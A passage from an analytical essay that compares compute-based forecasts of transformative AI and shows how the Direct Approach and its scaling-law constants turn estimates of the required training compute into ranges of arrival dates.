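| Cotra, 2022, added anchor | 2020 | 3e29 | one anchor only | 6e28 | 4e26 |
| Davidson, 2023, all tasks | 2020 | 1e36 | 1e32 to 1e39 | 2e35 | 1e33 |
| Davidson, 2023, 20% of tasks | 2020 | 1e32 | 1e28 to 1e35 | 2e31 | 1e29 |
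| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | none | 8e34 | 1e30 to 1e35 | no conversion | no conversion |
| Barnett, 2023 | 2022 or 2023 | 1e32 | central value only | 4e31 | 1e30 to 4e30 |
| *GATE*, 2025, as 2020 FLOP | 2020 | 3e36 | 1e33 to 1e41 | 6e35 | 4e33 |
| *GATE*, 2025, as 2025 FLOP | 2025 | 3e36 | 1e33 to 1e41 | 2e36 | 1e36 |

The ranges differ in kind. Cotra's is the rough 50% interval from her weights, and Davidson's range for all tasks applies his two changes to that interval. His range for 20% of tasks subtracts a gap of one to eight orders of magnitude from 1e36. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give no algorithm year because they assume researchers have already solved the basic problems of building AGI. Applying six years of progress to their estimate would mean assuming that those solutions existed in 2020.

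Cotra and Davidson disagree much less than their central values suggest, because they estimate the requirements for different things. Cotra revised her estimate in 2022 mainly because she changed her mind about which abilities would transform the world, not because she had found that training a model to learn efficiently would take less compute. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders disagree with her more deeply, about both the brain's speed and the data a model needs, but the two disagreements partly cancel out. *GATE* adds no independent evidence about the requirement. Its two rows differ by a factor of about 240 at the faster rate of algorithmic progress, only because they assume algorithms from different years.

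The choice of rate matters more than the difference between Cotra's and Davidson's central values. But the faster rate may not apply equally to every estimate. It reduces Cotra's added anchor to 4e26 FLOP, slightly less than the estimated compute used for Grok 4 in 2025. Since Grok 4 did not transform the economy, either that anchor was too low or its requirement fell more slowly than the faster rate implies. Cotra's limits would also rule out such a large reduction for short-horizon training, whose compute requirement she expected to fall only about 30-fold by 2100.

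*GATE* also limits how far better algorithms can reduce the requirement. By default, efficiency can improve at most 10,000-fold after 2025, although the accompanying explanation gives the limit as 100,000-fold. Users can set it anywhere from 50-fold to 100 million-fold. With a 10,000-fold limit, a requirement of 3e36 FLOP can never fall below 3e32 FLOP.

Epoch AI, which built the model, calls this limit highly speculative. One argument for expecting large gains is that a human lifetime takes only 1e24 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude less than Davidson's figure for AGI. Another is that algorithms had improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014, and Epoch AI thought another four were more likely than not. A leading image-recognition model could also have been trained with ten orders of magnitude less compute, according to one theoretical calculation. We can't tell from these arguments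 how much of the possible gain researchers will achieve.

### What lies between 1e27 and 1e33?

None of the forecasts in the table uses 1e27 to 1e33 FLOP as its range. The closest match in Cotra's report is the range covered by the three anchors with the lowest compute estimates, which together had 35% of the weight. Their medians run from 1e27 FLOP for the lifetime anchor, before she cut the low end of its distribution, to 3e33 FLOP for the genome anchor, half an order of magnitude above 1e33.

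A forecaster who puts all the probability for 2020 algorithms inside this band therefore disagrees strongly with Cotra's original weights. They have to believe that short-horizon training will be enough, that the genome anchor is roughly right, or that developers can train a model about as efficiently as a person learns.

The same band means something different with 2026 algorithms. Treating each anchor as a point at its median, and using 1e28 for the lifetime anchor after the cut, gives:

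| Algorithms assumed | Weight below the band | Weight inside | Weight above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| 2026, after progress of 30% a year | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| 2026, after progress of 200% a year | 5% | 60% | 35% |

At the faster rate, the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, moves into the band between 1e27 and 1e33. A forecaster could then accept Cotra's 2020 weights and still think the requirement is more likely than not to lie in that band.

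The band is also easier to defend if transformative AI means AI that accelerates research or automates part of the economy, rather than AI that can replace all human cognitive work. With 2020 algorithms, Davidson's threshold for automating 20% of cognitive tasks is inside the band, but his threshold for automating all of them is 1,000 times its upper end. Cotra's added anchor is also inside the band, and she considered it relevant mainly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to count as transformative.

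## Can scaling laws give the range without biology?

After criticising Cotra's anchors, Barnett helped develop a replacement, called the Direct Approach, that doesn't use the brain. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) start from measurements of how language models improve with more training compute. They ask how much training a model would need before an expert could no longer tell its writing from a human's, even over a text as long as a scientific paper. They reason that such a model must be at least as competent as the people it imitates.

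### What the gap in the loss measures

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is its average surprise at the token that actually comes, so a better model has a lower loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla study, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

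N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because it could not predict exactly which word a writer will choose. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss, the gap between the model's loss and a perfect model's.

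Suppose an ideal judge knows how likely a human and the model each are to write any given token. This gap equals the average amount of evidence each token gives the judge about which of them wrote the text, so a model with half the gap takes twice as much text to detect.

Suppose the judge starts with even odds and stops at 90% confidence, when the odds reach nine to one. The natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2. The judge ends up on the right side 90% of the time and on the wrong side 10% of the time, so the average evidence needed is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 units. Hence:

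tokens needed by an ideal judge ≈ 1.76 ÷ gap

Chinchilla, the model that gave the study its nickname, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its gap is about 0.25 under the published constants, so an ideal judge would need about seven tokens to detect it.

### k-performance and the slowdown factor

Barnett and Besiroglu call the average amount of text that a judge needs the model's k-performance, or k. In their chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, so the program's k is 250 moves. Most games end sooner, so the program probably plays at about grandmaster level or better.

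Human judges miss most of the evidence that an ideal judge would use. To allow for this, Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the ideal judge's figure by a slowdown factor:

k ≈ 1.76 × slowdown ÷ gap

With a slowdown factor of 50, the seven tokens for Chinchilla become about 350. The factor can mean that people react too weakly to each piece of evidence, or that they notice only one piece in 50. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) points out that judges who knew they were reacting too weakly could correct for it. This objection is weaker under the second reading, because judges couldn't correct for evidence they never noticed.

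To forecast transformative AI, Barnett and Besiroglu need values for k and the slowdown. Their colleagues at Epoch AI supplied both in an internal poll. The poll put k between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens with 80% probability, which implies a median of about 21,000. Epoch AI chose scientific papers, which average about 5,600 tokens, as the guide for k because it thinks AI that can produce genuine scientific work would probably transform the economy. The slowdown has a median of 53 and a 70% chance of lying between about 10 and 290. Epoch AI calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective input because it had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges detect a model.

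In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the blog post that introduced the method, Barnett suggests choosing the slowdown by looking at an existing model. Someone who thinks Chinchilla can reason coherently over the length of a tweet, but not a short blog post, should choose a value between about 10 and 50.

### Why the answer is so wide

With the median values, the model's gap has to shrink to 1.76 × 53 ÷ 21,000, or about 0.0044, which is about 55 times smaller than Chinchilla's. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach that gap.

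If a developer divides compute between parameters and data in the best way, both penalties shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is −0.0952/0.62, or about −0.154. Making the gap ten times smaller therefore takes 10^(1/0.154) times as much compute, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude more. Making it 55 times smaller takes about 11.3 orders of magnitude more. Chinchilla's training used about 6e23 FLOP, so the 55-fold reduction would take about 1e35 FLOP.

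Any uncertainty about k grows in the same way. The poll's 80% range for k covers just over two orders of magnitude (a factor of 111), which becomes about 13 orders of magnitude of compute. The 80% range for the slowdown produces about 12. If the two errors are independent, the combined 80% range is about 18 orders of magnitude and the 50% interval is about nine, compared with seven for the rough 50% interval from Cotra's six anchors.

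The slowdown also lowers the median estimate by 11 orders of magnitude, from about 1e46 FLOP with an ideal judge and the same k. The slowdown's median value comes from an internal poll.

Barnett and Besiroglu argue that this uncertainty is easier to reduce by experiment than the uncertainty in biological anchors. They propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and asking them to stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing the volunteers with an ideal judge would give the slowdown. Even a perfect measurement of the slowdown would leave the 13 orders of magnitude of uncertainty that come from k. To learn about k, they suggest applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where researchers already know how much compute was enough.

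### Do the constants hold up?

Epoch AI's description of its forecasting model gives A as 306, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 406.4. If the code also used the smaller number, it lowered the requirement by a factor of about 2.3, which hardly matters here.

A later correction to the Chinchilla formula matters much more. Barnett and Besiroglu were among the researchers who tried to reproduce the formula a year after proposing the Direct Approach. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the constants had made the fit worse. By their fit, the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, whereas the original formula implied about 70.

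*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had already fitted the same formula to results from C4, a collection of web text, on the assumption that α and β are equal. The table applies each set of constants to the median k and slowdown:

| Constants | α | β | OOM of compute per tenfold increase in k | Requirement (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 6.5 | 1e35 |
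| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 6.5 | 6e34 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 5.6 | 3e32 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 5.7 | 3e32 |

The corrected constants lower the requirement by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. They also narrow the spread due to k alone from 13 orders of magnitude to about 11.5. Epoch AI's log of changes to its forecasting model ends in March 2024, before the correction appeared, so its published results still use the older constants.

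A formula that fits the original data well may still fail when extrapolated to the requirements in the table, which are roughly nine to eleven orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla's training run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original data well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute grows. Barnett lists this extrapolation among the method's weaknesses and notes that Cotra's forecast also depends on extrapolating scaling laws.

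The constants also come from general internet text, and scientific writing may be harder to learn. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett replies that the exponents appear similar across kinds of data, although the other constants vary. He suggests that a forecaster could allow for harder data by adding, for example, two orders of magnitude of compute. With the original exponents, this correction is right if the gap on scientific text is about twice as large at every level of compute.

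### An upper bound, and how Epoch AI lowers it

Barnett and Besiroglu describe their result as a soft upper bound, like Karnofsky's limit from brute force, because developers may find a method that needs less compute than near-perfect imitation. A Go program, for example, can play brilliantly without imitating humans well enough to fool an expert.

Epoch AI made two adjustments before using the estimate in its forecasts. It first accounted for training runs of up to about 1e25 FLOP not having produced transformative AI. It treated transformative AI as something that might arrive at any time, with a chance that rises with the size of the largest training runs, so each year without it also counts somewhat against requirements a little above 1e25 FLOP. This avoided the abrupt jump at 1e25 FLOP that would have come from removing all the probability below that level.

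In July 2023, Epoch AI added a second adjustment to turn the upper bound into an estimate of the requirement itself. It shrinks the distance from 1e25, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of its original length:

new power of ten = 25 + 5/7 × (old power of ten − 25)

A requirement of 1e32 FLOP becomes 1e30, and 1e39 becomes 1e35. Epoch AI thought the bound was probably at most a few orders of magnitude too high if developers kept using the current kind of language model, but it did not derive the fraction from data.

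The rescaling lowers the median, as intended, but it also narrows the distribution by two sevenths. The narrowing is hard to justify, because learning that an estimate is too high by some unknown amount should normally make a forecaster less certain of the true value. The narrower distribution is right only if the bound is too high by a fixed share of its distance from 1e25.

The next table shows how much the rescaling and the corrected constants change the result. Its figures hold each set of constants fixed and omit the adjustment for past training runs, so they are not Epoch AI's published figures.

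| Version, with 2022 algorithms | Median (FLOP) | 50% interval (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original constants | 1e35 | 2e30 to 6e39 |
| Original constants, rescaled | 2e32 | 7e28 to 3e35 |
| Corrected constants | 3e32 | 3e28 to 3e36 |
| Corrected constants, rescaled | 2e30 | 3e27 to 2e33 |

The last interval is nearly the same as the band from 1e27 to 1e33, but half of the probability lies outside it. The match also depends on the rescaling. Without the rescaling, the upper quartile is about three orders of magnitude higher.

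### Barnett's own estimate

When he introduced the method in February 2023, Barnett gave a central estimate of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms and called 1e40 a reasonable hard upper bound. By May he had settled on a distribution for 2023 algorithms, centred near 1e32 FLOP with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If that distribution is normal on a logarithmic scale, its 50% interval runs from about 1e30 to 1e34 FLOP, and about 58% of the probability lies between 1e27 and 1e33, with 37% above that band and 5% below.

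This is much narrower than the Direct Approach alone supports. The poll's answers imply a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude with the original constants, or five after the rescaling, so most of the extra precision must come from Barnett's judgement about k, the slowdown or other evidence.

He also defines the requirement unusually, as the size of the largest training run in the year before transformative AI arrives, assuming nobody deliberately delays it. The year of arrival is the first in which world output or energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30%, or in which fewer than a billion people are alive. Firms would need time to put a capable system to work, and the largest training runs would probably keep growing in the meantime, so his figure may be higher than the minimum compute needed.

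### Is imitating text enough?

The upper bound holds only if a model that reaches the required gap is competent. One of several reasons to doubt this concerns E. A reader of Barnett's post argued that E is just the lowest loss this type of model can reach on this data, and need not equal the true unpredictability of text. Barnett replied that the two should agree for a sufficiently flexible model, but conceded that real models are not flexible enough, partly because they can use only a limited amount of earlier text.

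If the lowest loss the model can reach is even 0.01 above the true unpredictability of text, then with a slowdown of 53 the model's k could never exceed about 9,000 tokens, however much compute the developer used. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E with a standard error of 0.03, so they could not detect a difference that small from their data.

The loss is also a poor guide to rare mistakes, because it measures how well the model predicts human text, while a judge reads text that the model wrote. A model could write like a person except that one token in 230, on average, is an absurdity no person would write. Giving absurdities that much probability raises the loss by only about 0.0044, the gap that the median forecast requires. Yet a 21,000-token paper by the model would contain about 90 absurdities, and an expert would notice the first few. The slowdown factor fails here because it discounts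 blatant errors as heavily as subtle ones. The outside reviewer made a related point about image generators, whose pictures can look convincing except for a badly drawn hand. Developers can remove many of these errors by other means, such as further training, but the scaling law doesn't show how much compute that takes.

Other readers questioned whether writing papers is the right test. An important new paper goes beyond everything published before it, so a model might learn to imitate the existing literature without being able to add to it. Barnett answers that language models already write poems that aren't in their training data, which suggests they learn some of the skills behind the text. Poems are weak evidence that models will make scientific discoveries, which also have to be true. Research also requires experiments. Barnett treats them as part of producing a good paper, since a genuine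 paper reports real results, but he acknowledges that this is a simplification. On physical work, he replies that people can do nearly 40% of American jobs entirely remotely, so automating intellectual work alone could greatly speed up growth.

Barnett accepted that forecasters might eventually have to use scores on practical tests instead of the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple formula can predict scores on several popular tests directly from the training budget, if the ratio of data to parameters stays fixed. Forecasters using this approach wouldn't have to interpret the loss, but they would still have to decide which score counts as transformative.

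Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, is harder to fit into the method because the Chinchilla formula describes models that learn to predict text. A model rewarded for correct answers can become more capable while its writing becomes less like a person's, so its k might fall as it becomes more useful. Barnett and Besiroglu note that researchers have found similar power laws in reinforcement learning, but the constants for text prediction do not carry over, and a reward has no natural equivalent of E.

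Their best reply is that an upper bound allows for methods that need less compute, and reinforcement learning is one of them. If imitation alone would work at 1e35 FLOP, discovering a method that needs only 1e29 would leave the bound correct but make it much less useful for predicting when transformative AI will arrive. Barnett himself thought the most likely outcome was that the Direct Approach would prove useless for that purpose.

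## How does a range of compute become a 50% interval of dates?

The width of a date interval depends on how many orders of magnitude separate the quartiles of the compute requirement, and on how many orders of magnitude of compute developers add each year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the step from compute to dates "simple division", which is accurate if growth is steady, the forecaster knows its rate, and the range contains all of the forecaster's probability. The examples below use round numbers and are not published forecasts. They start with all three conditions in place and then drop them one at a time.

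### Dividing orders of magnitude by growth

Suppose the largest affordable training run uses C FLOP today and grows by g OOM a year. Developers can then afford a requirement of R FLOP after

years until affordable = (log10 R − log10 C) ÷ g

Applying this to the upper and lower quartiles and subtracting one from the other removes C:

width of the 50% interval in years = (log10 of the upper quartile − log10 of the lower quartile) ÷ g

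Today's compute therefore shifts the interval without changing its length. With a log-uniform distribution, half of the range lies between the quartiles, so the interval's length is half the number of OOM in the range, divided by g.

Two growth rates serve as examples. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the yearly growth in physical training compute at 3.6x, or 0.56 OOM. It puts growth at 10.7x, or 1.03 OOM, once a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is included. (It also gives 3.6x as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson had expected, so the lower rate can stand for their view as well.)

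| Range of the requirement (FLOP) | Quartiles (FLOP) | OOM between quartiles | Interval at 3.6x a year | Interval at 10.7x a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1e28 to 1e31 | 6e28 to 2e30 | 1.5 | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 1e27 to 1e33 | 3e28 to 3e31 | 3 | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 1e27 to 1e38 | 6e29 to 2e35 | 5.5 | 9.9 years | 5.3 years |

The conversion from widths to dates starts from Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025 and assumes a requirement based on 2025 algorithms. For the middle row, growth of 3.6x a year gives a 50% interval from late 2028 to early 2034, with a median in mid-2031. Growth of 10.7x a year gives spring 2027 to early 2030, with a median in autumn 2028.

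The length of the interval depends as much on the growth rate as on the range of compute. A forecaster who expects growth of 3.6x a year would have to narrow the range from six orders of magnitude to about 3.2 to get an interval as short as the one that six orders of magnitude gives at 10.7x a year.

Raising only the top of the range also delays the early end of the interval. Between the second and third rows, the forecaster's lower bound stays at 1e27, but the lower quartile rises from 3e28 to 6e29 because a log-uniform distribution spreads the same probability over more orders of magnitude. At 3.6x growth a year, this moves the 25th percentile from late 2028 to the end of 2030.

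### Counting algorithmic progress once

The interval is 2.9 years whether a forecaster divides the requirement by three each year and lets physical compute grow 3.6x a year, or fixes the requirement at its 2025 level and lets effective compute grow 10.7x a year.

A forecaster who does both by mistake calculates that the gap closes by about 32x (1.5 OOM) a year, and gets an interval of only two years. A forecaster who fixes the requirement at 2025 algorithms but counts only growth in physical compute gets 5.4 years, which is right only if algorithms stop improving.

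Using the wrong base year causes a different error. Suppose the range from 1e27 to 1e33 assumes 2020 algorithms, but the forecaster compares it with effective compute measured in 2025 FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year, the requirement is too high by a factor of 243, or 2.4 OOM. With effective compute growing 10.7x a year, every date comes out 2.3 years too late. The interval is still 2.9 years wide, so a reader can't spot the mistake from the interval alone.

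### When growth slows

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. At 5x, or 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, the range from 1e27 to 1e33 gives a 50% interval of 4.3 years. Other growth rates within the confidence interval change this only a little, to 5.0 years at 4x and 3.9 years at 6x.

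A later slowdown matters much more. The next table again starts from 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025 and counts physical compute only:

| Growth of available compute | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5x a year throughout | early 2028 | early 2030 | spring 2032 | 4.3 years |
| 5x a year to mid-2030, then 0.25 OOM a year | early 2028 | early 2030 | autumn 2035 | 7.6 years |
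| Steady growth to 2e29 FLOP in mid-2030, then 0.25 OOM a year | end of 2028 | spring 2033 | spring 2039 | 10.3 years |

In the second row, developers reach the lower quartile and the median before growth slows, so only the upper quartile moves later. The third row assumes an earlier slowdown, because growth of 5x a year until mid-2030 would take the largest run to about 1.6e30 FLOP. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, estimated that 2e29 FLOP would likely be possible by then, with electric power as the first constraint and chip manufacturing as the second. If that is right, growth slows before developers reach the median, and the interval is more than twice as long as the simple rule gives.

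The rate of 0.25 OOM a year comes from an argument about lead times, the delay between planning an AI project and deploying the result. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days, but a large data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to its lead times. Investors want to see returns at one scale before they pay for the next, so longer lead times slow growth. In 2025, OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. The extra year of lead time raises that to 3.9 years, or about 0.26 OOM a year.

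This is a mild reading of the argument, since Epoch AI lets the delays accumulate, which moves OpenAI's first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. But Epoch AI also concedes that each tenfold increase could add as little as four months of delay, and that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. The argument also applies more directly to a company's total compute than to its largest training run. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that developers could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for one or two more years by devoting a larger share of their chips to training.

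Growth from longer training runs may also end sooner. Epoch AI finds that the duration of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027. Compute growth would then fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, and the interval would lengthen from 4.3 to 5.4 years, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

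The figures for 2026 don't yet show the larger slowdown. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent decline is not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, spending on compute was still growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI in late 2026. OpenAI's rate is higher than the 2.2x the lead-time argument started from. But under that argument, the effect should be strongest at scales of hundreds of billions of dollars, which no company has reached.

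For intervals that extend past the middle of the century, the chip industry may limit growth in compute. A reader of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* noted that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC spent $17 billion on a factory that opened in 2020. If these trends continued, one factory would cost as much as the world's entire annual output by about 2080. Another reader replied that newer factories also produce more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly stable. The first reader answered that this stops helping once the economy can't afford even one new factory, since nobody can build just a fraction of one.

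### Two forecasts with slowing growth

In a 2022 projection, Epoch AI held the requirement fixed and varied only the supply of compute. Training compute was then doubling every six months. In the simulations, growth later returned to roughly the pace of Moore's law, a doubling about every 20 months. Epoch AI gave a 75% weight to the fast trend lasting about eight more years, 20% to about 12 years and 5% to about 18.

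| Requirement | Central date | 95% interval | Years before the central date | Years after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's lowest anchor | August 2030 | January 2029 to May 2038 | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| Her median, about 2e34 FLOP | August 2046 | June 2039 to July 2060 | 7.2 | 13.9 |
| Her highest anchor | May 2072 | January 2057 to June 2089 | 15.3 | 17.1 |

The first interval is the most lopsided because it depends mainly on whether the fast trend lasts long enough to reach the requirement. If it does, developers reach the requirement within a year or two. If the trend ends just short, the last order of magnitude takes several years. By the time developers reach the highest anchor, the fast trend has ended in nearly every simulation.

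These projections leave out algorithmic progress, so their dates are too late if the compute requirement assumes 2020 algorithms. They also underestimated growth in compute over the first few years. The top of the projected range for 2025 was about 1.4e26 FLOP, but Grok 4 used an estimated 5e26.

Cotra's forecast shows how much a slowdown can add to the interval of dates when the compute range is wide. The rough quartiles from her weights, 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP, are seven orders of magnitude (OOM) apart. At her starting rates for spending, prices and algorithms combined, the gap to the medium- and long-horizon anchors closes by about 0.42 OOM a year. If those rates held, the 50% interval would span about 17 years (seven divided by 0.42).

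Her published probabilities imply an interval about three times as long. Linear interpolation between her figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100 puts the quartiles near 2039 and 2095. Her actual upper quartile is probably somewhat earlier, because the probability rises faster just after 2050 than near 2100. Even so, most of the width comes from the limits she placed on spending, hardware and algorithms.

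### Does algorithmic progress slow down too?

Algorithmic progress can prevent a slowdown in compute growth from affecting the interval. If physical compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15x a year, or 1.18 OOM. Starting from 5e26 in mid-2025, it passes the upper quartile of the 1e27 to 1e33 range in the second half of 2029, so a slowdown in mid-2030 would come too late to change the interval.

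But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so both kinds of progress may slow down together. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this link. They assume that the efficiency of algorithms, A, grows with the compute used for experiments, E, and that new ideas may become harder to find as A rises:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

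When experimental compute (E) grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency (A) eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If the growth rate of experimental compute halves, so does the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

They apply the model to the time horizon, a measure of progress used by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, they forecast a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if past growth continues. For 80% success, the delay is seven years. The harder milestone is delayed more because more of the progress towards it happens after growth has slowed. The date for the upper quartile of a compute range is delayed more for the same reason.

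The evidence for this model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, each tenfold increase multiplied the horizon by roughly the same factor, with some levelling off at the top. They do not consider this result decisive. They also assume that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips.

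The link matters most for wide ranges. Take the range from 1e27 to 1e38 FLOP, with effective compute growing 15x a year until mid-2030:

- With no slowdown, the interval is 4.7 years.
- If physical growth falls to 0.25 OOM a year but efficiency still triples annually, it is 6.1 years.
- If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute, it is 8.8 years.

Growth might also speed up, as it does in Davidson's model once AI starts to contribute to research. If available compute grows 3.6x a year until it reaches the median of the 1e27 to 1e33 range, and by twice as many OOM a year after that, the interval shrinks from 5.4 to 4.0 years. Again, only the late side moves. Epoch AI warns that forecasting models like its own, which extrapolate trends without any feedback from AI to research, can overstate the chance of very late dates.

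### When the growth rate is uncertain

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the price of compute. Barnett had made the same complaint.

Suppose a forecaster uses a compute range of 1e27 to 1e33 and gives a 50% probability each to growth of 3.6x and 10.7x a year. The resulting 50% interval runs from autumn 2027 to summer 2031, or 3.8 years. A single growth rate halfway between the two, at 0.79 OOM a year, gives the same interval, so the interval doesn't reflect the forecaster's uncertainty about growth.

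The mixture of growth rates does widen the 80% interval, which runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The interval is 6.1 years at the single middle rate and 8.0 years with the mixture. The 10th percentile stays where it was, but the 90th moves from autumn 2032 to autumn 2034 because high compute requirements take much longer to reach when growth is slow.

A reader of Barnett's comment had expected more uncertainty to thicken both tails. A bell-shaped distribution of requirements thickens the early tail a little, but in this example a log-uniform distribution leaves it unchanged. The reader's conclusion also depends on the original single value. If it was 3.6x, allowing a 50% chance of 10.7x makes the whole forecast earlier.

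Forecasts of growth have differed by more than these two rates do. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares Epoch AI's early inputs with answers from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Some participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

| Input | Epoch AI, before October 2023 | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
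| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic progress (OOM a year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Growth in spending on the largest run (a year) | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |

Adding Cotra's trend in hardware prices, 0.12 OOM a year, turns these into total growth rates. If the quartiles are three OOM apart, Epoch AI's inputs give an interval 2.9 to 6.6 years long, and the superforecasters' inputs give one 8.2 to 12.6 years long. These ranges are somewhat too wide, because one end combines the lowest values of both inputs and the other combines the highest. Two people who agreed about the compute requirement could therefore publish intervals that differ in length by a factor of four.

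### Probability beyond the range

Few forecasters are certain that the requirement lies within their range. Suppose a forecaster leaves a 10% chance that it is above 1e33 FLOP and spreads the other 90% log-uniformly from 1e27 to 1e33. The quartiles become 5e28 and 1e32 FLOP, which are 3.3 OOM apart instead of 3. The date interval grows from 5.4 to 6.0 years at 3.6x growth a year, and from 2.9 to 3.2 years at 10.7x. The quartiles are the same whether the 10% lies just above 1e33 or at 1e50.

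In general, if a share q of the probability lies above this range, the distance between the quartiles is

3 ÷ (1 − q) OOM, as long as q is no more than 25%

With 25% of the probability beyond the range, the upper quartile is at the top of the range, four OOM above the lower quartile. If more than 25% lies beyond it, the upper quartile has no definite value unless the forecaster also says how that probability is distributed. With 30%, for example, the lower quartile is about 1e29 and the median about 2e31, but the upper quartile can only be given as "more than 1e33". An accurate summary would give the lower quartile, the median and the probability that the requirement lies outside the range.

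Supply can have the same effect if ceilings on spending, hardware and algorithms keep some requirements inside the range out of reach. Epoch AI puts the 90th percentile of Cotra's forecast after 2100. She had reserved 10% for requirements above all her anchors, and her limits on growth put some of the remaining probability beyond 2100 too.

Until January 2024, Epoch AI's forecasting model, which uses the Direct Approach, rescaled its probabilities so that transformative AI had a 100% chance of arriving by 2100. This left out the chance that it arrives later or never. Without the rescaling, the model gives a probability of 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates are 2025, 2029 and 2084.

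Rescaling these results again would barely change the early dates, but it would move the 90th percentile from 2084 to the year in which the original probability reaches 82%, which is before 2050. The earlier date assumes that transformative AI arrives this century, whereas 2084 allows for the possibility that it doesn't.

### Passing part of the range without success

Each larger training run that fails to produce transformative AI removes some of the range. Suppose developers pass 1e28 FLOP and nothing transformative follows. A forecaster who started with a log-uniform distribution from 1e27 to 1e33 should drop the first OOM and spread its probability over the other five:

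| | Before | After passing 1e28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range (FLOP) | 1e27 to 1e33 | 1e28 to 1e33 |
| Lower quartile | 3e28 | 2e29 |
| Median | 1e30 | 3e30 |
| Upper quartile | 3e31 | 6e31 |
| OOM between quartiles | 3 | 2.5 |
| Interval at 3.6x a year | 5.4 years | 4.5 years |

The forecast becomes both later and more precise. The median rises by half an OOM for every OOM that developers pass without success, so at a steady growth rate the median date moves half a year later for each year without success. The original distribution already implied this delay, so a forecaster who keeps moving the date back at this rate may be applying the original forecast rather than making excuses. A delay of more than half a year per year would need another explanation, such as slower growth.

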